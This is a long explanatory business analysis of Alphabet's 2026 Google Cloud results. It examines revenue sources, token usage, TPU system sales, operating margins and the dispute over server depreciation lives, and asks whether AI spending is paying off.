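# Google Cloud's first $20 billion quarter as evidence that AI spending pays off

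## What Alphabet reported in April 2026 and what would count as a payoff

Google Cloud is the part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that sells computing power, software and artificial intelligence (AI) to businesses. On 29 April 2026, Alphabet (2026) reported that Google Cloud's revenue for the first three months of the year was $20.03 billion, up 63% from $12.26 billion in the same months of 2025. It was Google Cloud's first quarter above $20 billion. Alphabet's total revenue was $109.9 billion, up 22% from a year earlier, or 19% at constant exchange rates.

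The figures drew wide attention because Alphabet and its rivals were spending record sums on data centres and chips for AI, and investors could not yet tell whether the companies would earn the money back. Many took the quarter as a sign that Alphabet would. Its shares rose almost 7% in after-hours trading, and Gerut (2026), in *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending*, judged that only Google had convinced investors. S&P Global's *Alphabet postQ snapshot* (2026) said more cautiously that the results had helped confidence that the spending was "beginning to translate into meaningful revenue and profitability gains".

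An investment pays off when its returns cover its full cost, including the cost of the capital tied up in it. Strong sales alone are not enough to show that an investment has paid off.

### How far the results beat expectations

Analysts had expected Google Cloud to grow quickly, but it grew even faster. Their average revenue forecast was $18.05 billion according to CNBC, as cited by Quartz (2026), and $18.41 billion according to investingLive (2026). Michael West Media's *Alphabet Q1 tops estimates, Google Cloud revenue soars* (2026) cites expected growth of 50.1% from the data firm LSEG, or revenue of about $18.4 billion.

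There is no official consensus forecast. Each data firm collects forecasts from its own set of brokers and averages them by its own rules, so two firms can get different averages from much the same analysts. S&P Global's *See market expectations more clearly with standardized global Estimates* describes how the firm drops forecasts for North American companies once they are about 180 days old, leaves out any that ignore a company's latest guidance, and, where analysts calculate a figure in different ways, keeps only forecasts that use the majority's method. The difference between averages hardly matters here, since Google Cloud beat the higher one by about 9% and the lower one by 11%.

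The surprise in profit was larger. Google Cloud made $6.6 billion before interest and tax, three times the $2.2 billion of a year earlier and well above the $5 billion consensus recorded by S&P Global. That consensus was an unreliable benchmark, however, because analysts did not know very well what the business costs to run. Two days before the results, Otto (2026) noted in *Alphabet earnings preview* that their forecasts of Google Cloud's profit margin ranged from 11.6% to 34% because they made different assumptions about its costs. The actual margin was 32.9%, near the top of that range.

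Alphabet's net income also rose, by 81% to $62.6 billion, but this had little to do with Google Cloud. Its shares in other companies gained $36.9 billion in value during the quarter, which added $28.7 billion to net income after tax.

### Alphabet's segments

Alphabet divides its business into three segments. Google Services includes Search, YouTube, Android, Maps and the company's devices, and makes most of its money from advertising. Google Cloud includes Google Cloud Platform (GCP), which rents out computing, storage, data tools and AI models; Workspace, a set of communication and office tools; and other services for businesses. Other Bets is a group of younger ventures, the best known of which is the driverless-car company Waymo. Alphabet reports some costs outside these segments, as Alphabet-level activities.

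| First quarter, $ billion | Revenue 2025 | Revenue 2026 | Operating income 2025 | Operating income 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | 77.3 | 89.6 | 32.7 | 40.6 |
| Google Cloud | 12.3 | 20.0 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Other Bets | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| Alphabet-level activities | – | – | −3.0 | −5.4 |
| Alphabet (with currency hedging) | 90.2 | 109.9 | 30.6 | 39.7 |

Google Cloud's share of Alphabet's revenue has grown from 13.6% to 18% in a year (Oreskovic, 2026, *Google Cloud revenue is now 18% of Alphabet’s business*). Advertising still brings in most of the company's revenue.

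Alphabet puts some of the cost of developing its general AI models, including researchers' pay and computing, in the Alphabet-level line. Google Cloud sells access to those models, so its $6.6 billion of profit excludes at least part of the cost of creating them.

### How a cloud business earns money

A cloud company buys land, buildings, network equipment and servers, then rents them out. It charges either by use (for each hour of a chip, or for each batch of text that an AI model processes) or under a contract that commits the customer for several years. On the quarter's earnings call, Alphabet (2026) told investors that about 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. Many of the servers hold Nvidia's graphics processors, and others hold tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. Google rents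 out TPUs through its cloud and in 2026 also agreed to sell some to selected customers for their own data centres. Only a few companies, known as hyperscalers, run computing on this scale. The main ones besides Alphabet are Amazon, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Microsoft, with Azure.

In a hypothetical example of how the accounting works, a cloud company buys a server for $600 and rents it out for $250 a year. Electricity, repairs and staff cost $90 a year. The example leaves out taxes.

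The $600 is capital expenditure, or capex, which is cash spent on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips. The company spreads this cost over the server's useful life, the number of years it expects the server to be of use, rather than charging it all against profit in the year it pays. With a useful life of six years, about what Alphabet assumes for its own servers, the yearly charge, called depreciation, is $100. Operating income is revenue minus running costs and depreciation, which leaves $60 a year. The operating margin is operating income as a share of revenue, here 24%. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex. Depreciation does not reduce it, because no cash leaves the company when the charge is recorded.

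| The $600 server | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 250 | 250 | 1,500 |
| Running costs | 90 | 90 | 540 |
| Depreciation | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Operating income | 60 | 60 | 360 |
| Capex | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Free cash flow | −440 | 160 | 360 |

Operating income and free cash flow both total $360 over the server's life, but their timing differs. Although the company reports a steady profit from the first year, it does not recover its $600 until late in the fourth.

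Reported profit depends on the company's estimate of useful life. If the company had assumed four years, depreciation would be $150 a year and operating income $10 a year for as long as the charge lasted, but cash would be the same. Google extended the assumed life of its servers and networking hardware to six years. Soon after Google Cloud moved from loss to profit, the analyst Holger Mueller told SiliconANGLE (2023) that this decision was a key factor in its profitability.

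Fast growth widens the gap between profit and free cash flow. Suppose the company buys one server in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. Its operating income rises from $60 to $180 to $420, while its free cash flow falls from minus $440 to minus $720 to minus $1,280. A reader cannot tell from either figure whether the four newest servers will still have customers when they are five years old. Alphabet was in a similar but milder position in early 2026. It spent $35.7 billion on capex in the quarter and charged $6.5 billion of depreciation. Its free cash flow fell to $10.1 billion, from about $19 billion a year earlier, and stayed positive partly because advertising brings in so much cash.

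If a customer signs a contract to rent the server for three years, the company adds $750 to its backlog, which is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the company has not yet earned. It appears in company filings as "remaining performance obligations". After a year of service, the company has earned $250, and $500 remains in the backlog. Google Cloud's backlog was $462 billion at the end of March 2026.

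### Why investors were asking for proof

Alphabet's previous results had unsettled its shareholders. On 4 February 2026 it announced that it would spend between $175 billion and $185 billion on capex that year, up from $91.4 billion in 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*). Analysts had forecast an average of $115.3 billion by LSEG's count and $119.5 billion by Bloomberg's (IEEE ComSoc, 2026, *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars*). The shares dropped more than 6% in after-hours trading, then recovered most of the loss while executives spoke. At midday the next day they were down about 2.3%, which Jander (2026), in *Can Google Keep Its Balance with Gigantic Capex?*, attributed to the size of the plan, since the results themselves had been excellent. Barton Crockett, an analyst at Rosenblatt, warned that Alphabet's free cash flow could fall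 by more than 90% in 2026, to around $5 billion, according to *Why Alphabet's stock is falling despite booming cloud growth*.

Amazon fared worse after announcing a $200 billion spending plan the following day, when analysts had expected about $150 billion. Its shares lost 9% on 6 February, and Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026) attributed the fall to worry that the bet on AI "may not pay off in the long run". Reuters' *Amazon shares slide as $200 billion outlay fans fears over AI returns* (2026) put the combined plans of the large American technology companies at more than $630 billion and reported that investors were comparing them with the dot-com boom of the early 2000s. That boom helped to build the modern internet, but many of the companies that financed the infrastructure earned only modest returns, even though demand for the internet turned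 out to be real.

Alphabet's executives defended the spending. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in February that Google expected to be short of computing capacity all year, and Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said the investment was already producing results across the business. Analysts at the research firm MoffettNathanson doubted that Amazon would spend so much without signs of demand, but added that "the margin of error is shrinking".

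This was still the mood in late April. Otto wrote that the market had been critical of heavy spending "without a clear ROIC", meaning return on invested capital, the yearly profit a company earns on the money it has put in. On the evening of Alphabet's results, an analyst asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, what signs he would look for that the company was on the way to a healthy return. Zuckerberg called this "a very technical question" and spoke of building leading models and products first. Meta's shares fell by more than 6% in after-hours trading. Alphabet could point to revenue, and Soni and Sophia wrote for Reuters the next day that investors were increasingly rewarding companies that turned spending into clear revenue growth.

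### Three questions about the return

Revenue growth is one part of a payoff. Whether Alphabet's spending on AI pays off depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Do customers buy AI services at the prices charged?
2. Do the sales cover the full cost, including depreciation and the development of the AI models?
3. Does the cash come back before the equipment is worn out or obsolete?

The April results are strong evidence that customers are buying Google Cloud's services at current prices. Pichai told analysts on the call that cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand.

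A company can report an operating profit on the invented server without covering its cost of capital. Suppose customers book every hour, but competition holds the rent down to $200 a year. The company still reports an operating profit of $10 a year. Over six years it collects $660 after running costs on the $600 it spent, a return of less than 3% a year. If its lenders and shareholders could have earned 8% elsewhere, the server has not covered the cost of their capital.

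Or suppose the rent is $250 again, and customers come for an AI model that costs the company $70 per server each year to develop. If the company books that cost outside its cloud segment, the segment reports a $60 profit on the server while the company as a whole loses $10.

Obsolescence can also turn the investment into a loss, even if demand is perfect until a better chip arrives. If a much better chip appears after three years and nobody will rent the old server at a worthwhile price, the company will have reported a $60 profit in each of those years but recovered only $480 of the server's $600 cost. It will also have to write off the $300 that remains on its books.

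When analysts asked about returns, Alphabet's executives mostly talked about growth. Ashkenazi described the growth rates of Search and Google Cloud as "the proof point, the ROIC" on past capex. Such growth is consistent with a good return, but also with the early years of the server that earns less than 3%. Justin Post of Bank of America asked whether the very large contracts with AI companies would earn margins like those of the existing cloud business. Pichai declined to comment on specific contracts. He said that Alphabet divides its scarce capacity according to "a robust ROIC framework", but gave no figures from it.

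Ashkenazi warned that the investment would keep raising depreciation and energy costs. If Alphabet depreciates a server over six years, one it switched on in March 2026 will be charged against its profits until early 2032.

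## Revenue: where Google Cloud's growth came from

Google Cloud's revenue growth has accelerated every quarter since the start of 2025. It reached 63% in the results reported in April 2026 and kept rising, and by the third quarter of 2026 revenue was double that of a year earlier.

| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Growth on a year earlier | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 12.3 | 28% | 3% |
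| Q2 2025 | 13.6 | 32% | 11% |
| Q3 2025 | 15.2 | 34% | 11% |
| Q4 2025 | 17.7 | 48% | 17% |
| Q1 2026 | 20.0 | 63% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 24.8 | 82% | 24% |
| Q3 2026 | 30.7 | 103% | 24% |

Google Cloud's sales were running at over $70 billion a year at the end of 2025, according to Alphabet's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Sales in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to nearly $123 billion a year. The latest figures come from StorageNewsletter's *Alphabet* (2026), a reprint of the July results, and Haranas's *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (2026).

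The last column of the table shows that revenue rose by 13% between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, down from 17% the quarter before. The annual growth rate reported in April still jumped from 48% to 63%, because it was measured against a weak first quarter in 2025. (First quarters are also two days shorter than fourth quarters, which slightly reduces revenue for a business that charges largely by use.) Quarterly growth clearly sped up after April, to 24% in each of the next two quarters. Investors who saw a sudden acceleration in the April figures were right about the direction, but those figures were weaker evidence for it than they seemed.

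Exchange rates also helped a little, accounting for about $3 billion of Alphabet's $109.9 billion in total revenue. If they helped Google Cloud in the same proportion, its growth at constant exchange rates was about 59%. They do not explain later growth, since AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026), a summary of the October earnings call, gives Alphabet's third-quarter growth as 25% both with and without currency effects.

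### What grew in the first quarter

Google Cloud took in $7.8 billion more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. On the April call, Alphabet named four sources of the increase:

- AI solutions, which are products that run on Google's own AI models, chiefly the Gemini family. Ashkenazi called them the largest contributor.
- AI infrastructure, meaning TPUs and Nvidia's graphics processors that customers rent to train or run models of their own.
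- Core GCP, which covers ordinary computing and storage, data analysis and cybersecurity. Ashkenazi called its contribution "sizable".
- Workspace, where revenue grew at a "strong double digit" rate because customers bought more seats and paid more for each.

She gave no dollar amount for any of them. She said GCP as a whole grew much faster than Google Cloud's 63%, so Workspace must have grown more slowly.

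Pichai added that AI solutions were Google Cloud's main source of growth for the first time. Six months earlier, when Alphabet (2025) reported growth of 34%, it had listed core products first among the causes, ahead of AI infrastructure and generative AI. But such lists are not always ordered by size. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) credited the 82% growth to "AI infrastructure and AI solutions", while the press release of the same day put solutions first. The executives said outright which source was largest only in April.

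Growth led by AI solutions is somewhat better evidence of lasting demand than growth led by rented chips would be, although many buyers of AI solutions are still experimenting. A retailer that pays for Gemini wants to use the model in its own business. A company that rents thousands of chips may be training a model that has no paying users yet, and its ability to keep renting depends on finding some.

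These categories overlap. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said in October that customers who build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) also buy computing power to run them, storage for their memories and databases for them to consult, as Haranas reports. Much of that spending presumably falls under core GCP. AI therefore probably brought about more of the growth than the two AI categories account for, but nobody outside the company can say how much more.

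### What "nearly 800%" leaves open

On the April call, Pichai said that revenue from products built on Google's generative AI models had grown by nearly 800% in a year, to nearly nine times its earlier level. Without the starting amount, we can't calculate that revenue in dollars.

These products' share of Google Cloud's growth depends heavily on their starting revenue, as two hypothetical figures show. If they earned $100 million in the first quarter of 2025, they earned about $900 million a year later, and the extra $800 million made up a tenth of Google Cloud's growth. If they started at $500 million, they reached $4.5 billion, and the extra $4 billion made up just over half.

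If the four ranked sources account for all of the growth, the largest contributed at least a quarter of it, or $1.9 billion. Later in the call Pichai used the 800% figure for "enterprise AI solutions", which suggests that the two labels cover the same products. If they do, revenue from AI solutions rose from at least $240 million to at least $2.2 billion, so the lower of the two invented starting points is too low. Unless some other part of the business shrank, AI solutions cannot have grown by more than the whole $7.8 billion, so their revenue was at most about $8.7 billion in the quarter.

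This leaves AI solutions with between 11% and 44% of Google Cloud's revenue. Even the low end, an annual rate of nearly $9 billion, is a substantial business to have built in a year. But the range is too wide for anyone to compare these sales with the cost of developing and running the models behind them.

Several other growth rates from the call have the same weakness, because Alphabet did not give their starting points. The number of people using Gemini Enterprise (Google's service for building and running agents at work) through a paid plan grew by 40% in three months, and the number of contracts worth between $100 million and $1 billion doubled in a year. Customers also outpaced their initial commitments by 45%. This figure is more informative because it reflects actual use, whereas customers can sign large contracts out of optimism.

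### What Wiz added

Part of the growth came from Wiz, a cloud security company that Google bought for $29.5 billion. Google Cloud's revenue has included Wiz's since the purchase closed on 11 March 2026. In its filing for the quarter, Alphabet (2026) gives the price and the value of Wiz's technology and customer relationships, but not Wiz's revenue.

Wiz's effect on the April figures must have been small, because Google owned it for only 21 days of the quarter. If Wiz's annual revenue was $1 billion, it added about $58 million in that time, and if it was $2 billion, about $115 million. Both annual figures are assumptions, and the second is meant to be generous. Even at $2 billion a year, Wiz would have supplied at most 1.5% of the $7.8 billion increase, and Google Cloud would still have grown by more than 62% without it.

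Wiz contributed more in the following quarters, which included its revenue for the full three months. On the same assumptions, it brought in between $250 million and $500 million a quarter. That is roughly two to four percentage points of the 82% growth in the second quarter, and two to three points of the 103% in the third. This growth came from an acquisition rather than from Alphabet's investment in data centres, but it explains very little of the acceleration.

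### Why tokens are not revenue

Alphabet also reports how much customers use its models, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text (often parts of words) that a language model reads and writes. In April 2026, its models were processing more than 16 billion tokens a minute for customers whose software connects to them directly through an application programming interface (API), up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. By the third quarter, the rate had reached nearly 32 billion.

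API customers generally pay by the token, so more tokens tend to mean more revenue, but token prices vary so much that the count gives only a loose idea of the amount. At a hypothetical average price of 10 cents per million tokens, 16 billion tokens a minute would bring in about $200 million a quarter, compared with over $4 billion at $2 per million. Actual prices depend on whether the model is reading or writing text and on which model it is. Google's small "Flash" models cost much less than its largest.

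Prices also tend to fall as chips improve. Pichai told analysts that Google's newest TPU for running models gives 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation. If competition forced Google to pass that saving on in full, customers would have to use 80% more tokens to keep Google's revenue level. The amount of useful work per token also varies, because an agent that plans, checks and retries can use many times as many tokens on a task as a model that answers once.

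Token use grew faster than Google Cloud's revenue. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, token use grew by 60% and revenue by 13%. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, token use roughly doubled while revenue grew by 53%. Part of the gap arises because the token count covers only direct use of the API, whereas the revenue includes Workspace seats, rented chips and everything else Google Cloud sells.

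Token counts are better evidence of how widely customers have adopted the models. Over the 12 months to April, 330 Google Cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens, and 35 of them processed more than ten trillion. In October Kurian said that about 75 customers had used at least ten trillion on Gemini Enterprise, and that those already using the service a year earlier had more than quadrupled their spending on it. Of these figures, the increase in spending is the most direct evidence about revenue, though it too was given without a starting amount.

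### Growth limited by computing capacity

Other evidence supports Pichai's remark that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand. In July Alphabet's management said it would temporarily use computing capacity from other firms, such as SpaceX, to serve large customers, even though this was expensive in the short term, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of that quarter's call with a summary in Chinese. In October the company still had too little capacity, and it planned to use more from outside in the fourth quarter at some cost to its margin. These arrangements are stronger evidence of unmet demand than the remark itself, because a company would be unlikely to rent expensive machines without customers waiting for them.

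The remark and the renting don't show how large the unmet demand was, whether it will last, or whether today's prices will hold once supply catches up. To illustrate the last point, suppose the invented cloud company with the $600 servers has 100 of them, and customers want to rent 130 at $250 a year each. It takes in $25,000 and can truthfully tell investors that its revenue would have been $32,500 with more capacity. It then expands to 150 servers while its rivals also expand, and it has to cut the rent to $200 to fill them all. Its revenue rises by 20% to $30,000, but the investment has become a bad one, because at that rent a server returns less than 3% a year, well short of the cost of capital.

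Shortages can also inflate the demand a seller sees. Customers who fear they will not get enough chips may reserve more than they need, or ask several suppliers for the same capacity, and then cancel or cut back when the shortage eases. There is no direct evidence that Google's customers were doing this in 2026, but it is common in industries with long waiting times, and sellers find it hard to detect while the shortage lasts.

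When capacity is the limit, revenue depends on how fast the company can switch on new machines. At the end of March, Alphabet had $108.6 billion of buildings and equipment not yet in service, $30 billion more than three months before. The technical infrastructure already in service had cost $217.9 billion, up 7% over the same period. So part of the acceleration after April may have come from new machines that customers were already waiting for, rather than from a new surge in demand. That would mean Alphabet can sell new capacity quickly, which is good news for the company, but also that growth during this catch-up period is a poor guide to growth afterwards.

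### Who gets the scarce chips

Google Cloud's customers also compete for capacity with Google itself. Pichai said in April that Google allocates capacity by starting with what Google DeepMind, its AI research laboratory, needs to train the most advanced models, because everything else builds on them. It then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and its other main products, and weighs them against the demand it expects from Google Cloud's customers. In July, management described a similar order, with frontier model development first, followed by Search, YouTube and Google Cloud.

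Google therefore caused part of the shortage itself. It could have sold more computing in the first quarter by training fewer models, but then it would have had less to offer in AI solutions, which contributed the most to growth. This is a reasonable trade, and it means Google Cloud missed some revenue because Alphabet chose to use computing for its own research.

When a Wells Fargo analyst asked how Alphabet divided its computing between internal use and cloud customers, Pichai gave no percentages. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much of Google Cloud's later growth came from new machines and how much from giving customers a larger share of existing ones. A chip that moves from Search to a cloud customer raises Google Cloud's revenue, but Alphabet as a whole gains only the difference between what the customer pays and what the chip was worth to Search.

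### Selling TPUs instead of renting them

In mid-2026, Google Cloud began earning revenue from selling complete TPU systems. Kurian says each system includes hardware, software, compilers (programs that translate a customer's code into instructions for the chip) and optical networking, all assembled by Google. Some buyers want the machines nearby. Pichai cited financial trading firms, which run very demanding calculations, and said that some leading AI laboratories wanted them too. Higher sales volumes also lower what Google pays for its own chips. In IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, Kurian presents direct sales and rental as separate business models for the same technology.

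Renting out chips and selling systems produce very different revenue figures. When Google rents out a chip, it keeps and depreciates the chip, and records revenue as the customer uses it over several years. When it sells a system, it records the revenue when control passes to the buyer, which in practice depends on when the system ships. A system awaiting sale counts as inventory rather than capex, and Google charges its cost against profit when the sale goes through.

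Suppose the invented company could either rent out its server for $250 a year or sell it for $750. Renting brings in $62.50 every quarter. Selling brings in $750 in the first quarter, 12 times as much, and nothing after that. A company that moves from renting to selling therefore grows very fast for a while, but has to keep finding new buyers to match its recent revenue. Ashkenazi warned in April that revenue from TPU hardware would fluctuate from quarter to quarter for this reason.

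The April results included no revenue from Alphabet's TPU agreements. Ashkenazi said then that the company would begin to record a small part of that revenue later in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. The first quarter's 63% growth so came from rentals, subscriptions and other services, which makes it easier to interpret than the higher rates that followed. By the July call, Alphabet had started to record system sales, but it still expected to record only a small part of the total in 2026.

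By October, TPU system sales had become "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Kurian said that GCP still accounted for the vast majority of Google Cloud's revenue and that growth without the system sales was "very, very strong", but he gave no figure for either. Google Cloud had grown by 82% in the second quarter. To match that rate in the third quarter without system sales, it needed $27.6 billion of its $30.7 billion in revenue to come from the rest of the business. Growth in the rest of the business was therefore still accelerating if TPU systems brought in less than about $3.1 billion, and slowing if they brought in more (leaving aside the small amount of system sales in the second quarter).

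For instance, everything else grew by 89% if system sales came to $2 billion, but by only 70% if they came to $5 billion. Kurian's description could fit either rate. Hardware will probably matter more in the following quarters, since AlphaSense notes that management expected system sales to keep rising in the fourth quarter and to be considerably higher in 2027.

Google also supplies TPU systems through other companies, including Oracle and Crux AI, a new AI infrastructure provider. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google owns a minority stake in Crux and has a $16.8 billion contract with it. When Google sells systems to a company like Crux, it can record the revenue on delivery, before anyone knows whether that company will find enough users for them. This revenue is weaker evidence of demand than the same amount from a bank or an AI laboratory that intends to use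 the chips itself.

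## Profit: what Cloud's margin includes and leaves out

Google Cloud's profit grew much faster than its revenue. Operating income tripled from $2.2 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $6.6 billion a year later, and the operating margin rose from 17.8% to 32.9%. Revenue grew by $7.77 billion and operating income by $4.42 billion, so Google Cloud's incremental margin, the share of added revenue it kept as operating income, was 57%.

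Google Cloud's margin nearly doubled in the same year that AI solutions became its main source of growth. Many investors had expected AI to make cloud computing less profitable because the chips cost so much, and on the April call Citi analyst Ron Josey reminded Alphabet's executives of the theory that AI revenue generally carries lower margins. The increase counts against that theory, but Alphabet publishes no margin for AI products alone, and some of the costs of AI appear in Google Cloud's accounts late or not at all.

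### Why the margin rose

Alphabet's filing for the quarter (2026) splits Google Cloud's costs into employees' pay and everything else. The rest includes the cost of using servers and data centres, including depreciation and electricity, as well as offices, advertising and legal costs.

| Per dollar of Google Cloud revenue | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | 44 cents | 32 cents |
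| Other costs | 38 cents | 35 cents |
| Operating income | 18 cents | 33 cents |

Staff costs rose by 19% while revenue rose by 63%, which accounts for about 12 of the 15 percentage points that the margin gained. Other costs rose by 50% and account for the remaining three points. Most of the improvement therefore came from spreading staff costs over far more revenue. Google Cloud can probably repeat some of that gain, but it is weak evidence about the return on data centres and chips, whose costs grew almost as fast as sales.

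Ashkenazi's explanation to Josey fits these figures. She attributed most of the rise to revenue growth, because some costs grow more slowly than revenue. She also credited efficient data centres, the use of AI to write code internally, and better use of office space. She did not address Josey's suggestion that pricing might also have helped. If the shortage of computing capacity allowed Google to charge more, part of the margin will disappear when supply catches up.

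Ashkenazi expected the purchase of Wiz to lower Cloud's margin by a low single-digit number of percentage points for the rest of 2026. Part of that reduction is an accounting charge. Alphabet valued Wiz's technology, customer relationships and brand at $8.3 billion and is deducting that sum from profit over seven to ten years, or about $250 million a quarter. That lowers the margin by about one percentage point on the second quarter's revenue of $24.8 billion.

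Google Cloud's operating margin kept rising in the third quarter. Operating income reached $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and the margin was 36.2%, up from 23.7% a year earlier. In a note cited in Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026), Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote that investors had worried the margin had peaked in the second quarter.

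The incremental margin fell. Google Cloud kept about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue it added in the year to the third quarter, compared with 57 cents in the year to the first. Possible reasons are Wiz, the expensive capacity that Google was renting from other companies, and sales of complete TPU systems, for which Alphabet reports no separate margin.

### Why depreciation arrives late

Alphabet's capex in the first quarter of 2026 was 107% higher than a year earlier, while its depreciation was only 44% higher, at $6.5 billion. Companies subtract depreciation, but not capex, when they calculate operating income, so most of the cost of the spending boom had not yet reduced reported profit.

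One cause is the time it takes to build. A company starts to depreciate a server or building only when it puts it into service, and $108.6 billion of Alphabet's property was not yet in service at the end of March. If 60% of this consists of servers with six-year lives and the rest lasts 20 years on average, it will add about $3.3 billion a quarter to depreciation once it is all running, an increase of about half over the first quarter's charge.

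The other cause is that depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. About 60% of the quarter's spending on technical infrastructure, or roughly $21 billion, went on servers. Depreciation on those servers is about $0.9 billion a quarter if spread over six years, and would be about $1.8 billion if spread over three.

These charges add up because Alphabet buys more servers each quarter while it is still depreciating the earlier ones. If it bought $21 billion of servers every quarter for six years, its depreciation on servers alone would reach $21 billion a quarter, more than three times what it charged on all its property in early 2026. Its actual spending has kept growing since then.

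This delay doesn't make the April margin false, because a server brings in no revenue while it is still in its crate. Its income and depreciation begin together. Google Cloud can keep its margin through a large rise in depreciation if the new machines bring in as much revenue relative to their cost as the current ones do. Ashkenazi told Josey that the push for efficiency was partly meant to prepare for higher depreciation. The April results could not show whether the new machines would earn enough, because many were not yet running.

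### The dispute over how long chips last

The depreciation charge also depends on the useful life a company chooses, and critics think the large technology companies have chosen lives that are too long. The best known is Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash. He estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and has called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", according to *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026). He mainly argues that Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and that each one shortens how long earlier chips are worth running.

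The companies make different assumptions about how long their servers will last. Microsoft raised its estimate from four years to six in 2022, and Google did the same in 2023. In January 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers and network equipment from six years to five because AI was speeding up technical change. In the same month Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years. All four buy similar machines, so the differences give some idea of how much judgement goes into the figure. Their new estimates are all well above the three years that pessimists favour.

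Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied to the criticism in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. There is good evidence that the chips physically last. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites three older Nvidia chips, the K80, V100 and P100, which large cloud companies kept in service for seven to nine years and retired while they still worked. Breakdowns are also rare. A research cluster with 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips and 608 of its newer H100s replaced only six in total, over 895 days for the A100s and 146 days for the H100s, which is well under 1% a year for either type.

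Zeoli also addresses a much higher failure rate, about 9% a year, that people often cite against the chips. It comes from Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, when faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. But Meta was counting interruptions, and most memory faults need only a software repair and a restart.

A chip that still works may earn very little, so rental prices are better evidence of what it earns, and in 2026 they favoured the companies. Carmen Li, who runs the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, said that rents for certain older chips were rising even as newer generations arrived. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief at the time, said in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but Li's figures are consistent with the claim.

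All these prices reflect a shortage, though. Duprey points out that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips. A company that is short of electricity may also retire a working chip early to free power for one that does several times as much work. And the rents are for Nvidia's chips, whereas Google relies heavily on its own TPUs, which customers could rent only from Google until 2026.

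In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting professor Rajgopal (2026) explains that a chip's useful life is meant to be the period over which the company expects to use it. Depreciation isn't meant to follow the chip's market price. By this definition, six years may well be right for Google's servers. American rules require a write-down only if the cash a group of assets is expected to bring in over its remaining life falls below its book value. Rajgopal adds that a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still make a bad investment in it.

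#### What a shorter life would do to Google Cloud

Alphabet does not publish Google Cloud's share of depreciation, but a rough calculation for the whole company shows how much the expense depends on the equipment's assumed life. At the end of March, Alphabet had servers and network equipment in service that had cost about $131 billion. Spread evenly over six years, that is $5.4 billion a quarter, compared with $8.2 billion over four years and $10.9 billion over three.

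If half of this fell on Google Cloud, its first-quarter margin would drop from 33% to about 26% with four-year lives and about 19% with three-year lives. Both figures are too low, since Alphabet would already have fully depreciated its oldest servers. Even on the critics' assumption, Google Cloud would have made a profit in the quarter, with a margin slightly above the one it reported a year earlier using six-year lives. The dispute matters more for later years, when Alphabet will be depreciating far more equipment.

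#### Rents that fall while the charge stays level

Zeoli's criticism seems stronger than Burry's. He accepts that chips last six years but argues that they earn most of their money early, when they are among the best available, while companies charge the same depreciation every year. Margins then look too high as long as most of the chips are new.

Suppose the invented $600 server still brings in $1,500 over six years and still costs $190 a year, including depreciation, but the rent it earns starts at $350 a year and falls by $40 each year.

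| The $600 server with falling rent | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 350 | 310 | 270 | 230 | 190 | 150 |
| Operating income | 160 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 | −40 |

Over its whole life the server still has a margin of 24%. But a company that buys one server in the first year, two in the second and four in the third will report a margin of 42% in the third year, because most of its servers are new. If it then stops growing, its margin will fall every year, even though every server performs as planned.

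Google Cloud's margin could be distorted in the same way, because the business is growing fast and has many new machines. There was little sign of this in 2026 because rents for older chips were rising, unlike in the example. The distortion would appear if the shortage ended and those rents began to fall as they usually do.

### AI research that no segment pays for

Alphabet charges data-centre costs to its segments roughly according to use, so when a customer queries Gemini through Google Cloud, the cost of producing the answer counts against Google Cloud's profit. Most of the cost of developing Gemini does not, because it falls in the Alphabet-level line. That line came to $5.4 billion in the first quarter, 78% more than a year earlier, and had reached $7.7 billion by the third, according to AlphaSense.

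The table shows what Google Cloud's margin would have been if Alphabet had charged it with none, half or all of that line.

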